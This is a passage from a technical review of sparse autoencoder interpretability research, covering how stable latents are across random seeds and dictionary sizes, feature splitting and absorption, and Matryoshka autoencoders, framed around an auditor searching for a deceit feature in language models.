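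This is reassuring about the average unstable latent, but it would not reassure an auditor about a rare one, because a latent that is crucial in one conversation in a million contributes almost nothing to a loss averaged over ordinary text.

Stability also rose with depth in GPT-2. The unstable share fell from 22 percent at layer 4 to 8 percent at layer 7 and 3 percent at layer 10, while the stable share rose from 34 to 48 percent. Image networks show the reverse pattern when researchers retrain the network itself. In Gemma-2-2B, the unstable share also fell with depth, from 4.2 to 0.5 percent. In Pythia-160m, with 65,536 latents, it rose from 5 percent at layer 4 to 47 percent at layer 7, then fell to 11 percent at layer 10. Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers of Pythia-160m and lower overlap in the early layers and the last one. Stability seems to rise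 with depth more often than it falls, but some of these trends probably reflect how well a given dictionary size suits a given layer.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost no latents were stable, though many still received descriptions that scored well. The stability of latents therefore distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, which whole-layer similarity scores sometimes fail to do.

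### The subspace that returns

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that when the seed changes, many unstable directions stay within the same region of activation space and only divide it up differently. They measured how many dimensions a set of directions effectively fills, a number that is low when a few dimensions account for most of the set. Unstable directions filled about 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, while equally large sets of stable directions filled about 80 percent. The main dimensions of one dictionary's unstable set also accounted for a second dictionary's unstable set nearly as well as the second set's own main dimensions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked about as well in others.

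Gerasimov and colleagues call this region "low-rank", which is a little generous. Sixty percent of 768 is about 460 dimensions, so agreement on it is weaker evidence than agreement on a ten-dimensional subspace would be. The classifier's transfer is better evidence, because the classifier has to distinguish unstable directions from stable ones in the same space.

Gerasimov and colleagues used synthetic data to test whether a shared subspace is enough to produce instability. In a 32-dimensional space, they placed 80 features in general directions and confined another 20 to a single plane. They summed eight features to make each data point and trained autoencoders from several seeds. The 80 general features reappeared almost every time. The 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the subspace they spanned was more similar between seeds than expected by chance.

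Rotation within the plane can't by itself explain this. Every direction in a plane is within 45 degrees of one of four directions at right angles, which is close enough to count as a match. For most of the features to go unmatched, the learned directions must either leave gaps in the plane or point partly out of it. Rotation is a much better explanation in hundreds of dimensions, where a rotated set of directions can easily fail to match any of the original ones. Gerasimov and colleagues present their model as one mechanism that could produce unstable latents and don't claim that it produces them all.

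If they are right, much of the instability is harmless, but this doesn't help a researcher who wants to name a single direction, because the shared subspace is unlabeled.

### Are abstract features the stable ones?

On the face of it, these results contradict the original worry, because latents about phrases and meanings persist across seeds more reliably than latents about spelling.

The table's percentages show what share of unstable latents concern substrings. To find what share of substring latents are unstable, we have to account for the table's larger number of stable latents. "Substring" appears in the descriptions of about 740 of the 6,547 stable latents and about 400 of the 1,020 unstable ones. Excluding latents of intermediate stability, about 35 percent of substring latents are unstable, compared with 2 percent of phrase latents. Substring latents are much more likely to be unstable,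 but most of those in the table are stable.

Firing frequency might explain some of the difference, because spelling latents such as "Tor" are often rare. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, paired the latents of TopK autoencoders trained separately on Pythia-160m. Average similarity was 0.51 for latents that fired fewer than about two times per million tokens, 0.84 for those that fired between 54 and 1,200 times, and 0.96 for the most frequent. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for frequency when they silenced latents but not when they counted words.

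Another study found that firing frequency is a poor predictor of stability. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders from three seeds on the middle layer of Pythia-70m and tried to predict which latents would reappear, using only statistics from a single run. They scored each statistic by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, so 0.5 is chance. Firing frequency scored 0.61 on Pythia-70m and 0.49 on GPT-2.

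The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lim and colleagues left out latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens (about 76 times per million), and Song and colleagues found their lowest similarities below that rate. So rarity probably matters a great deal among the rarest latents, which could easily include one for deceit, and not much elsewhere. If so, it explains only part of the contrast in wording.

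The descriptions may also be misleading. If a latent's direction blends several features, the latent fires on a jumble of tokens, and a language model asked to find the pattern may fall back on spelling. One unstable latent is described as firing on words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of", which seems more like a guess than a real feature of English. In such cases instability would cause the surface-level description, and the underlying feature could be abstract or low-level. Gerasimov and colleagues required descriptions to predict firing, which removes the worst guesses but perhaps not all of them.

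This evidence may not extend to more abstract features, such as deceit. A latent for "so as to" is more abstract than one for "Tor", but it still responds to a few adjacent words. Deceit involves a gap between what someone believes and what they say, and a reader may need several pages to notice it. This version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and it's doubtful whether a model of that size represents deceit as a single feature. For larger models, including Llama 3 8B, we have overall rates of overlap but no comparable sorting of latents by meaning.

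So the weak claim, that current tools recover abstract features less reliably than low-level ones, looks wrong for GPT-2 features ranging from spelling to phrases. Saying the same about features for deceit or goals would be a guess.

### Crowded directions return more often

Lim and colleagues found that latents with crowded directions were more likely to reappear when the autoencoder was retrained with a different seed. They measured *neighbour crowding*, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding alone scored 0.82 as a predictor of reappearance, and all six of their statistics together scored 0.87. They had expected isolated directions to be more stable, because training should recover a direction with no neighbours from every seed, whereas a crowded region leaves room for different arrangements.

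Lim and colleagues checked in two ways whether latents in crowded regions match more easily just because they have more candidates nearby. First, they rotated the second dictionary at random, which keeps its crowded regions but destroys any correspondence with the first. No pair then reached 0.7, and crowding did not predict which latents came closest. Second, they compared when the latents fired. Matched latents fired on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of 0.03 or less. Agreement was highest for the most crowded tenth of latents, at 0.95.

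These checks are convincing, and they seem to conflict with the subspace account. If latents are unstable because different seeds can divide a shared region in different ways, we might expect latents in crowded regions to be the least stable. Lim and colleagues take their result as evidence against one version of the account, in which a match is merely a direction in a shared region that happens to lie close enough. But that version concerns latents that match, and Gerasimov and colleagues propose shared subspaces to explain the ones that don't.

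The two measurements also differ in scale. Crowding depends on ten neighbours, while the subspace analysis uses more than a thousand directions at once. Two random directions in a 460-dimensional space typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.05, so unstable latents could all lie in such a space without having close neighbours. The crowding result does count against the idea that instability comes mainly from tight bundles of similar latents that each seed arranges differently, because crowded latents would then reappear less often.

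Nobody has yet shown whether crowded latents tend to be abstract. One result hints that less abstract latents may be more crowded. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that latents for single words in the first layer of GPT-2 were, on average, 4.7 times as similar to each other as the remaining latents were. That average covers all pairs, however, and a latent can be close to its ten nearest neighbours without resembling the rest.

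The share of stable latents depended heavily on how many were allowed to fire per token. Lim and colleagues count a latent as stable if it has a match in both other seeds. By that definition, 64 percent of latents were stable when 64 could fire per token, 56 percent when 128 could, and 3 percent when 256 could. Most latents in the last dictionary never fired, but only about 16 percent of those that did were stable. The network was the same throughout, so a low share of stable latents can result from the autoencoder's settings.

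All of these rates may be too high. Lim and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues each trained all their runs on the same text in the same order. Runs trained on the text in different orders would probably agree less.

### Fifteen latents for steps of reasoning

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) studies features closer to the abstract end of the scale. It catalogues the steps that language models take when they reason at length, such as checking an intermediate result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. Venhoff and colleagues averaged a model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and trained very small autoencoders on the averages. For one model, Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, the dictionary had 15 latents. A language model then described the function of the sentences that activated each latent,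 and 14 of the 15 resulting categories matched a label written by a person.

Venhoff and colleagues retrained this autoencoder from five seeds and matched latents with the Hungarian algorithm, again using a threshold of 0.7. On average, 93.3 percent of the latents matched, or 14 out of 15, and the mean cosine similarity was 0.89.

Backtracking is defined by its role in an argument and can be worded in many ways, so these latents are abstract in the sense that matters for deceit. This is weak evidence against the strong claim that such features have no definite direction to find.

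The 93 percent match rate is much weaker evidence on whether abstract features are more stable than low-level ones. A dictionary of 15 latents can capture only the broadest differences between sentences, and averaging removes most of the detail about individual words. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the high rate to the small dictionary and the sentence-level activations, which is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding about dictionary size. Separating the effect of abstraction from that of size would require an equally small dictionary of low-level features, perhaps trained on averages over letters or punctuation, and its features might well match at 93 percent too.

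### Matched latents that behave differently

A match in direction doesn't guarantee that two latents do the same job. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He removed a latent's contribution from the activations, let the rest of the model run, and recorded the change in its output. He then did the same with the latent's partner from another seed. A pair passed if

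‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖² ≤ 0.25,

which means that the two changes differ by at most half the size of the first.

Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. The test included every pair that the Hungarian algorithm produced for the sampled latents, even poor matches. When Li shuffled the partners, none passed.

Li also derives how far two latents' contributions differ at the layer where he removes them. Let c be the cosine similarity of their directions, ρ the corresponding similarity of their activity across inputs, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. The relative error is

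1 + r² − 2rcρ.

For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ². A pair that just meets the usual threshold of c = 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, even if the two latents fire in perfect proportion (ρ = 1). That is about twice the 0.25 that the test allows, which requires c to be at least 0.87. The error at this layer predicted the outcome of the full test for nearly 99 percent of pairs or more, so most matches near 0.7 would presumably fail it. Anyone steering a model with a recurring latent should require a much closer match than the studies of recurrence do.

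The same problem appears when researchers compare autoencoders from different sources. Cho and colleagues took two public families of autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and found 474 cases in which both had a latent for the same token at the same layer. They removed each latent and counted the later layers at which this disrupted the network's tendency towards that token. They considered the two families to agree on a case if their counts differed by no more than two layers.

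They agreed in 93 percent of cases for tokens from code and mathematics, such as "createElement", 48 percent for content words, and 29 percent for function words. In one case, removing the latent for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered the network's score for that token by 0.38 in one family and by 2.72 in the other. Cho and colleagues suggest that several latents represent each very common word, and that each family splits the representation among them differently.

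These figures measure agreement about a latent's effect, not how often latents reappear, because the comparison included only pairs found in both families. The families also differ in more than their seeds, including in dictionary size and training method. But every latent here responds to a single token, which is about as low-level as a feature in a language model can get. If agreement ranges from 29 to 93 percent among features like these, low-level explanations vary too much to be a fixed standard for judging abstract ones. Unexpectedly, agreement is lowest for some of the most common words in English.

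### How consistent could dictionaries be?

Song and colleagues object to the pessimism that followed the 30 percent figure. They argue that researchers can improve consistency between runs by making better choices, and should report it routinely. They measure consistency as the average absolute cosine similarity over the pairs that the Hungarian algorithm selects. On layer 8 of Pythia-160m, TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents reached 0.80.

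An average similarity of 0.80 does not mean that 80 percent of latents are shared. Every latent could have a similarity of 0.80, or four fifths could have 0.95 and the rest 0.20. In Song and colleagues' data, 83 percent of pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 42 percent comes from the same model, but it required two similarities of at least 0.7, and their dictionary was twice as large and trained on a different part of the network. Song and colleagues also chose each autoencoder's settings to make consistency as high as possible. The two results are compatible, and Song and colleagues' result suggests that careful tuning improves consistency.

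Matched latents with similar directions also had similar descriptions. A language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for the closest pairs and 1.7 for the most distant, in samples of 20 pairs each.

Studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is best. TopK did best in Song and colleagues' comparison, but Gerasimov and colleagues found the older type, which uses ReLU and a sparsity penalty, far more stable. With about 62 latents active, 81 percent of the older type's latents were stable and 0.3 percent unstable, compared with 52 and 10 percent for TopK with 64 active. Differences in tuning may explain part of the conflict, because the older type had many rarely active latents in Song and colleagues' experiments, and these lowered its average. However, the older type accounted for less of the variance in the activations, 83 percent compared with 89 percent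 for TopK.

In synthetic experiments, Song and colleagues found that two dictionaries can both match the true features closely and still differ from each other. They generated data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders with 160 latents. The dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other. With more latents than features, an autoencoder can represent the same feature in more than one acceptable way. When 80 latents had to represent 800 features, these figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

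A single dictionary can be too large for some features and too small for others. In further simulations, common groups of features received more than their share of latents and rare groups received too few.

### Repairs and what they cost

Several remedies change how the autoencoder is trained. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared size of the autoencoder's weights. On Pythia-70m, the share of working latents that recurred across three seeds, by Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. Steering the model's behaviour with latents that had a usable description also succeeded more often, in 13 percent of attempts, up from 6 percent.

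The penalty removed about 90 percent of the dictionary, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 latents in the version that Jedryszek and Crook used for steering. At a recurrence rate of 35 percent, roughly 600 of those recur, compared with at most about 330 in the original dictionary. The penalty therefore seems to increase the number of reproducible latents as well as remove others, though the number grew far less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would have given similar results. More than a third of the surviving latents that they sampled had no valid description.

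*Archetypal* autoencoders, which were developed for image models, tie each direction to typical examples from the data so that the directions depend less on the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues tried them on text and could not get them to reconstruct the activations competitively. Li also cites work by Brzozowski and Chung that traces the apparent stability of these autoencoders to how they are initialised and scored. If two runs start from nearly the same directions, we learn little about the network from their agreement at the end. The more recent *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes sparse coding, which searches for the best few features for each input.

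Gerasimov and colleagues reduced instability without changing the training objective. They pooled the latents of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the result as a new autoencoder. It had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary autoencoder and reconstructed the activations almost as well. Descriptions of its latents were slightly better at predicting when those latents fired (0.85 against 0.82), but it did slightly worse on two tests of making targeted changes to what a network computes. Most of the computation goes into training several autoencoders to produce one, although a modest number was enough.

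For an auditor, the selection rule is a bigger concern than the expense. If the rule keeps the latents that reappear most often, a deceit latent that only one run in ten finds would be among the first discarded, and the pooled dictionary would look more trustworthy without it. A researcher could instead keep the rare latents from all ten runs and test each one on stories about liars, which would give ten chances of catching the deceit latent rather than the one a single dictionary offers.

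## Changing the size of the sparse autoencoder

Researchers must choose how many latents a sparse autoencoder has, and nobody knows the right number for a real network. The choice matters most when we judge how abstract a feature is by its place in a hierarchy, because a larger dictionary affects general and specific features differently. A small dictionary may have a latent for "food" that a larger one lacks, even though the larger one has latents for many more kinds of food.

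### One latent becomes several

Researchers at Anthropic first described *feature splitting*, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one, in 2023 in a language model with a single layer. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, an encoding that turns any data into strings of letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third followed no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found the same splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

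The network might have many similar features that a small dictionary lumps together, as the Anthropic researchers conjectured in 2023. A general latent would then be a convenient summary, and losing it would matter little. Alternatively, the network might have separate features for "punctuation mark" and "comma", and the large dictionary might merge them because activating one latent is penalized less than activating two. In that case splitting hides a feature that the network may well use. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that once "punctuation mark" has split into latents for commas, periods and question marks, its direction remains only as a component of theirs.

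Sparsity alone does not limit the splitting, because an autoencoder with a latent for every combination of features could rebuild each activation from a single latent. *Do sparse autoencoders find true features*, a LessWrong discussion, notes that splitting features this far would discard all the structure in the data. It would take exponentially many latents, so no real dictionary can split features completely, but a larger dictionary can split them further than a smaller one.

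### Holes in general features

A general latent can also survive but fail to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this feature absorption and measured it in *A is for Absorption*. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, they found a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short", which has a latent of its own.

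The direction of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But on the word "short" it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the activations. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the word's first letter and silenced latents, silencing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. It had little effect once they had removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

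Chanin and colleagues reproduced the problem with four artificial features at right angles, each of strength 1. One was active on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. They then let the second feature occur only with the first, making the first the parent and the second the child. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent pointed halfway between the directions of the two features.

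This lowers the sparsity penalty, because the blended latent needs a strength of only √2 (about 1.41), while separate latents need a total of 2.

In this example, the parent loses a fifth of its cases without changing direction. The child still covers all its cases, but it turns by 45 degrees, so its cosine similarity with the original is 0.71. A researcher who compared only directions, with the usual threshold of 0.7, would conclude that neither feature had changed.

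To measure absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues first train an ordinary probe on the full activations to recognise a word's first letter. They then use *k-sparse probing*, which picks the k latents that together best predict the letter and trains a classifier on those alone. They start with one latent and add more as long as each addition raises the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.) For "L", the second latent helped a lot, because one latent fired on capital "L" and another on lowercase "l". Splits like this do little harm, since both latents are easy to find.

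Chanin and colleagues look for absorption in words that the probe classifies correctly even though none of the k latents activates. For each of these words, they estimate how much each remaining latent contributes to the model's answer. They count an absorption if one latent contributes far more than any other and its direction partly aligns with the letter's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

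Every dictionary tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in dictionaries with more latents and in those that allowed fewer latents to fire at once. When few latents were active, the letter latents tended to fire wrongly only rarely but to miss many words. Allowing more latents to fire tended to reduce the misses but increase the wrong firings. The true absorption rates are probably higher than the measured ones, because the method ignores cases where absorption is spread across several latents or the main latent fires weakly.

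A larger dictionary can therefore make a general feature less reliable while the specific ones keep their full coverage. A latent that an auditor uses to detect deceit might not fire on phishing emails merely because phishing emails have their own latent. The general feature in these measurements concerns only spelling, but Bussmann and colleagues report a case closer to meaning, in a small model trained on children's stories. A latent for female words in a 300-latent dictionary fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent.

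None of this helps the strong claim, because the probe recovered the first letter from the same activations on which the latent failed.

Sparsity can also favour the parent. Suppose that k children of one parent are active at once, that each contributes a part of length α of its own, and that every active latent costs λ. Using the parent's latent alone leaves an error of kα² and costs λ. Using one latent for each child leaves no error but costs kλ. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

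λ > α²k / (k − 1),

which is the threshold that *HiPACE* (2026) derives. (Confusingly, it calls this outcome absorption too, although here the children disappear into the parent.) When only one child is active, the parent alone is never cheaper. First letters are always in that position, because a token is only one word at a time. Several kinds of deceit could easily occur together, so a general deceit latent might fare better than "starts with S" does.

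### New latents and reworked ones

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether any dictionary size produces the definitive list of a network's features. The paper defines a set of units as *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, with atomic meaning that the units don't break down into smaller ones.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues took GPT-2 dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 latents and moved latents from larger ones into smaller ones, a method they call *SAE stitching*. If the smaller dictionary then rebuilds the activations better, the new latent has added information, and they call it *novel*. If it rebuilds them worse, the dictionary already had that information and now contains it twice. They call this kind of latent, which reworks old ones, a *reconstruction latent*. Trying every combination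 would take too long, so they sort GPT-2 latents by cosine similarity. A latent counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary (43 percent) were novel compared with the 768-latent one. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On texts where this latent is active, squared error is higher than on other texts by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one, so the smaller dictionary evidently misses information that the larger one captures.

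The rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary usually has to be to include it. Templeton and colleagues searched for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept was more likely than not to have its own latent once its frequency reached roughly one divided by the number of working latents, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. These concepts are all concrete, but a dictionary may lack latents for rare kinds of deceit for the same reason.

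The reworked latents are more troubling than the novel ones. Some resemble several latents in the smaller dictionary, as if the larger dictionary had combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent them with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. This is sparser, but the larger dictionary has no latent for blue.

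To see how far latents break down, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they call a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The breakdowns were informative enough that GPT-4o-mini, given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

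The meta-SAE results are weaker evidence that the network has no Einstein feature. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the features' directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. Related features may also have similar directions because they have similar effects on the output, as the Anthropic researchers suggested in 2023. A meta-SAE would then find shared components even if each feature were a separate unit.

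"Not canonical" therefore means that none of these dictionaries gave a complete list of indivisible features. It doesn't mean that the latents are arbitrary, that the network has no definite features, or that general features are the unstable ones. The meta-SAE's latents closely resemble those of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which suggests that general features such as "scientist" recur at different sizes, while combinations such as "Einstein" appear only at some. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

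### What larger dictionaries keep

Peng and colleagues give the main reply. Their theorems predict that a dictionary keeps the common features as it grows and adds rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, typically for search. For each model, they trained TopK autoencoders of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts.

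Peng and colleagues call a latent *persistent* if its direction has a match in every larger dictionary, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6 percent of latents for Gemini and 69.4 percent for Nemotron persisted through all five larger sizes. When they matched latents by their activity on the texts instead, the figures were 59.7 percent for Gemini and 66.4 percent for Nemotron.

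These results are compatible with the 43 percent of latents that were novel in GPT-2, because Leask and colleagues measure how much of a larger dictionary is new, while Peng and colleagues measure how much of a smaller one remains. In the smaller Gemini dictionary, 2,974 of the 4,096 latents persist, but that number is about 2 percent of the 131,072 latents in the larger one. A large dictionary can therefore keep most of a small one and still consist almost entirely of new latents.

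Latents also recurred when the training text changed. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Any two dictionaries for the same model shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Its directions matched in at most 15 percent of cases and typically in about 1 percent. One of the five collections contained all the others, which may have raised the highest overlaps between dictionaries, but even the lowest was far above the overlaps from principal component analysis.

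Peng and colleagues also retrained three of the Gemini dictionaries with a different random seed, which lets us separate the effect of size from the effect of chance.

| Latents | Matched in a second seed at the same size | Matched in every larger size |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

In the largest of these dictionaries, nearly half the latents failed to recur when only the seed changed, and only slightly more failed to recur when the size changed. In the smallest, changing the seed had little effect, but changing the size had a large one. The smallest dictionary also has the most general latents. It activates 32 of its 512 latents on each text, so the average latent fires on one text in 16, compared with one in 512 for the dictionary of 32,768. Very general latents therefore seem quite stable across seeds but much less stable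 across sizes.

Although the percentage of latents that matched between seeds fell, the number of matches rose from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. In dictionaries of at least 16,384 latents, more common latents were more likely to persist. A randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92 percent of the time.

### A general feature that comes back

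In the Gemini model, Peng and colleagues also found a real case of the pattern their theory predicts, in which a parent feature disappears at middle sizes and returns at large ones. The table shows, for each two-letter beginning, the percentage of words on which the best latent for "starts with a" fired.

| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
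| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

At 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" each had their own latent, whose direction mixed the two-letter beginning with "a" itself. At 131,072, they still had separate latents, but the general "a" latent again fired on nearly all of the words beginning with "a". The directions for the two-letter beginnings also seem to have lost the "a" component they shared. The median cosine similarity among the directions for "a" and its two-letter beginnings fell from 0.14 at 32,768 latents to 0.01 at 131,072.

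The limit on active latents also changed with dictionary size, from 32 per text in the 2,048-latent dictionary to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, researchers could keep general features by raising this limit, which takes much less compute than training a dictionary 64 times as large. The result also weakens the example as evidence that increasing size alone restores a lost parent feature.

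Peng and colleagues compared persistence before and after the change to the more generous setting, at three sizes in both models. Persistence fell in five of the six cases. For the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary, it fell from 72.6 to 58.7 percent. The setting that best preserves a parent's coverage may therefore not give the most repeatable directions.

The result for "a" fits a broader pattern. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that matched first letters and two-letter beginnings, continents and countries, and the ranks of biological classification from kingdom to genus. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries, so the specific categories could emerge without the general ones disappearing.

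### How far the reply carries

An embedding model is an easier case than a chatbot. It summarises a text in one vector, and Peng and colleagues used largely search queries, titles and short passages, so many of their latents are topics, such as trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and John Coltrane. A deceit latent in a chatbot, by contrast, would have to track deceit across an exchange, token by token. Chanin and colleagues studied language models and found absorption regardless of sparsity. Peng and colleagues call the activations inside language models a natural next test.

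Even in the embedding models, a general feature could be hard to find. When the input was only a city's name, no dictionary of any size reliably had a latent for the city's continent. Peng and colleagues got usable results only after they put the name into a question about which continent the city was in. Similarly, an embedding of a fraudulent letter might contain a lot of information about invoices and little about fraud, unless something in the text referred to fraud.

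The 70 percent figure also depends on the 0.7 threshold, and Li's experiments with silenced latents suggest that in many pairs that barely reach it, the two latents affect a network differently. The persistence figures are best read as evidence that a similar latent exists at each size. That is enough for someone who wants to know what a model represents, but not for someone who wants to steer it.

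Finally, a broad latent is not necessarily abstract, as with the latent for both senses of "bank". One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary fires on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the robots in the Transformers films, and the largest dictionary has separate latents for these. Losing such a latent is not evidence about how stable abstract features are.

### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

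Instead of looking for the right size, Bussmann and colleagues train several sizes at once. Their *Matryoshka* autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, orders its latents and requires the first few to rebuild the activations without help from the rest. The first m₁ latents form the innermost dictionary, the first m₂ form the next, and so on up to the full size. The training loss adds up the errors of all of them:

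L = ‖x − x′₁‖² + ‖x − x′₂‖² + … + ‖x − x′ₙ‖²,

where x′ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents. The sparsity comes from a limit on the average number of active latents or from a penalty. One configuration in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) nests 2,048 latents inside 8,192, and those inside 32,768.

The four-feature example shows how this protects a parent from absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary has the parent's latent but not the child's. On a text with both features, the inner dictionary's squared error is 1 if the parent's latent fires and 2 if it does not. Absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty by about 0.59λ, but it now raises the error by 1. It therefore lowers the total loss only if λ is above roughly 1.7, whereas in an ordinary autoencoder it does so for any λ above zero.

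Bussmann and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data arranged in a tree. In the ordinary autoencoder, a parent's latent stopped firing whenever one of its children was active, while in the Matryoshka version it kept firing. On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka autoencoder had a much lower absorption rate and less overlap between latents, but it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations. As the dictionary grew, its performance on practical tasks, such as erasing a chosen concept, often held steady or improved, while other types of autoencoder got worse.

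*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, also found that Matryoshka versions were far better at keeping concepts apart, despite slightly worse reconstruction. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used synthetic data, so the true features were known. Among five types of autoencoder with 4,096 latents each, the Matryoshka autoencoder's latents matched the true features best, although it reconstructed the data poorly. Its advantage shrank when very few latents could be active, apparently because many then never fired. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that the public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, which cover Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, also use a Matryoshka loss.

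A protected parent latent can still have a slightly wrong direction. If the inner dictionary has only one latent for pets, cats and dogs, its best direction is a blend of the three. Peng and colleagues calculate that, when cats and dogs are equally common, this blend has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the "pet" direction. *Feature Hedging* (2025) identifies correlated features as a general problem for narrow autoencoders, and the inner levels of a Matryoshka autoencoder are narrow by design. An auditor is probably still better off with this error, because a deceit latent skewed slightly towards the most common kinds of lie is less dangerous than one that misses some kinds.

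Keeping general latents also doesn't guarantee good explanations of them. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of autoencoders and ranked latents by *dominance*, their average share of the total activity on an input. The most dominant latents were harder to explain than the others and more often had near-duplicates. The ten that fired most often typically accounted for 7.8 percent of all activity, even in dictionaries with many thousands of latents. Latents that fire this often are presumably general in some sense, but they may be closer to the "transform" latent than to secrecy.

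More recent methods take other approaches to the problem. *Tree SAE* (2026) has the autoencoder explicitly learn the links between parent and child features. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to enforcing sparsity on each input separately, without keeping a feature's representation consistent across inputs. It adds a loss term that rewards this consistency, and reports substantially less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction.

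Peng and colleagues doubt that such additions are necessary, since they expect an ordinary autoencoder to recover both parent and child features if it is large enough and has the right number of active latents. A researcher could test this on a language model by training ordinary and Matryoshka dictionaries of 131,072 latents at several levels of sparsity, finding the latent in each that best detects deceit, and counting how many phishing emails, forged invoices and poker bluffs it misses.

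## Testing whether explanations of the same feature or circuit agree

After an autoencoder finds a latent, someone still has to interpret it, so the explanation can be unstable even if every training run returns the same direction.

### How a language model writes an explanation

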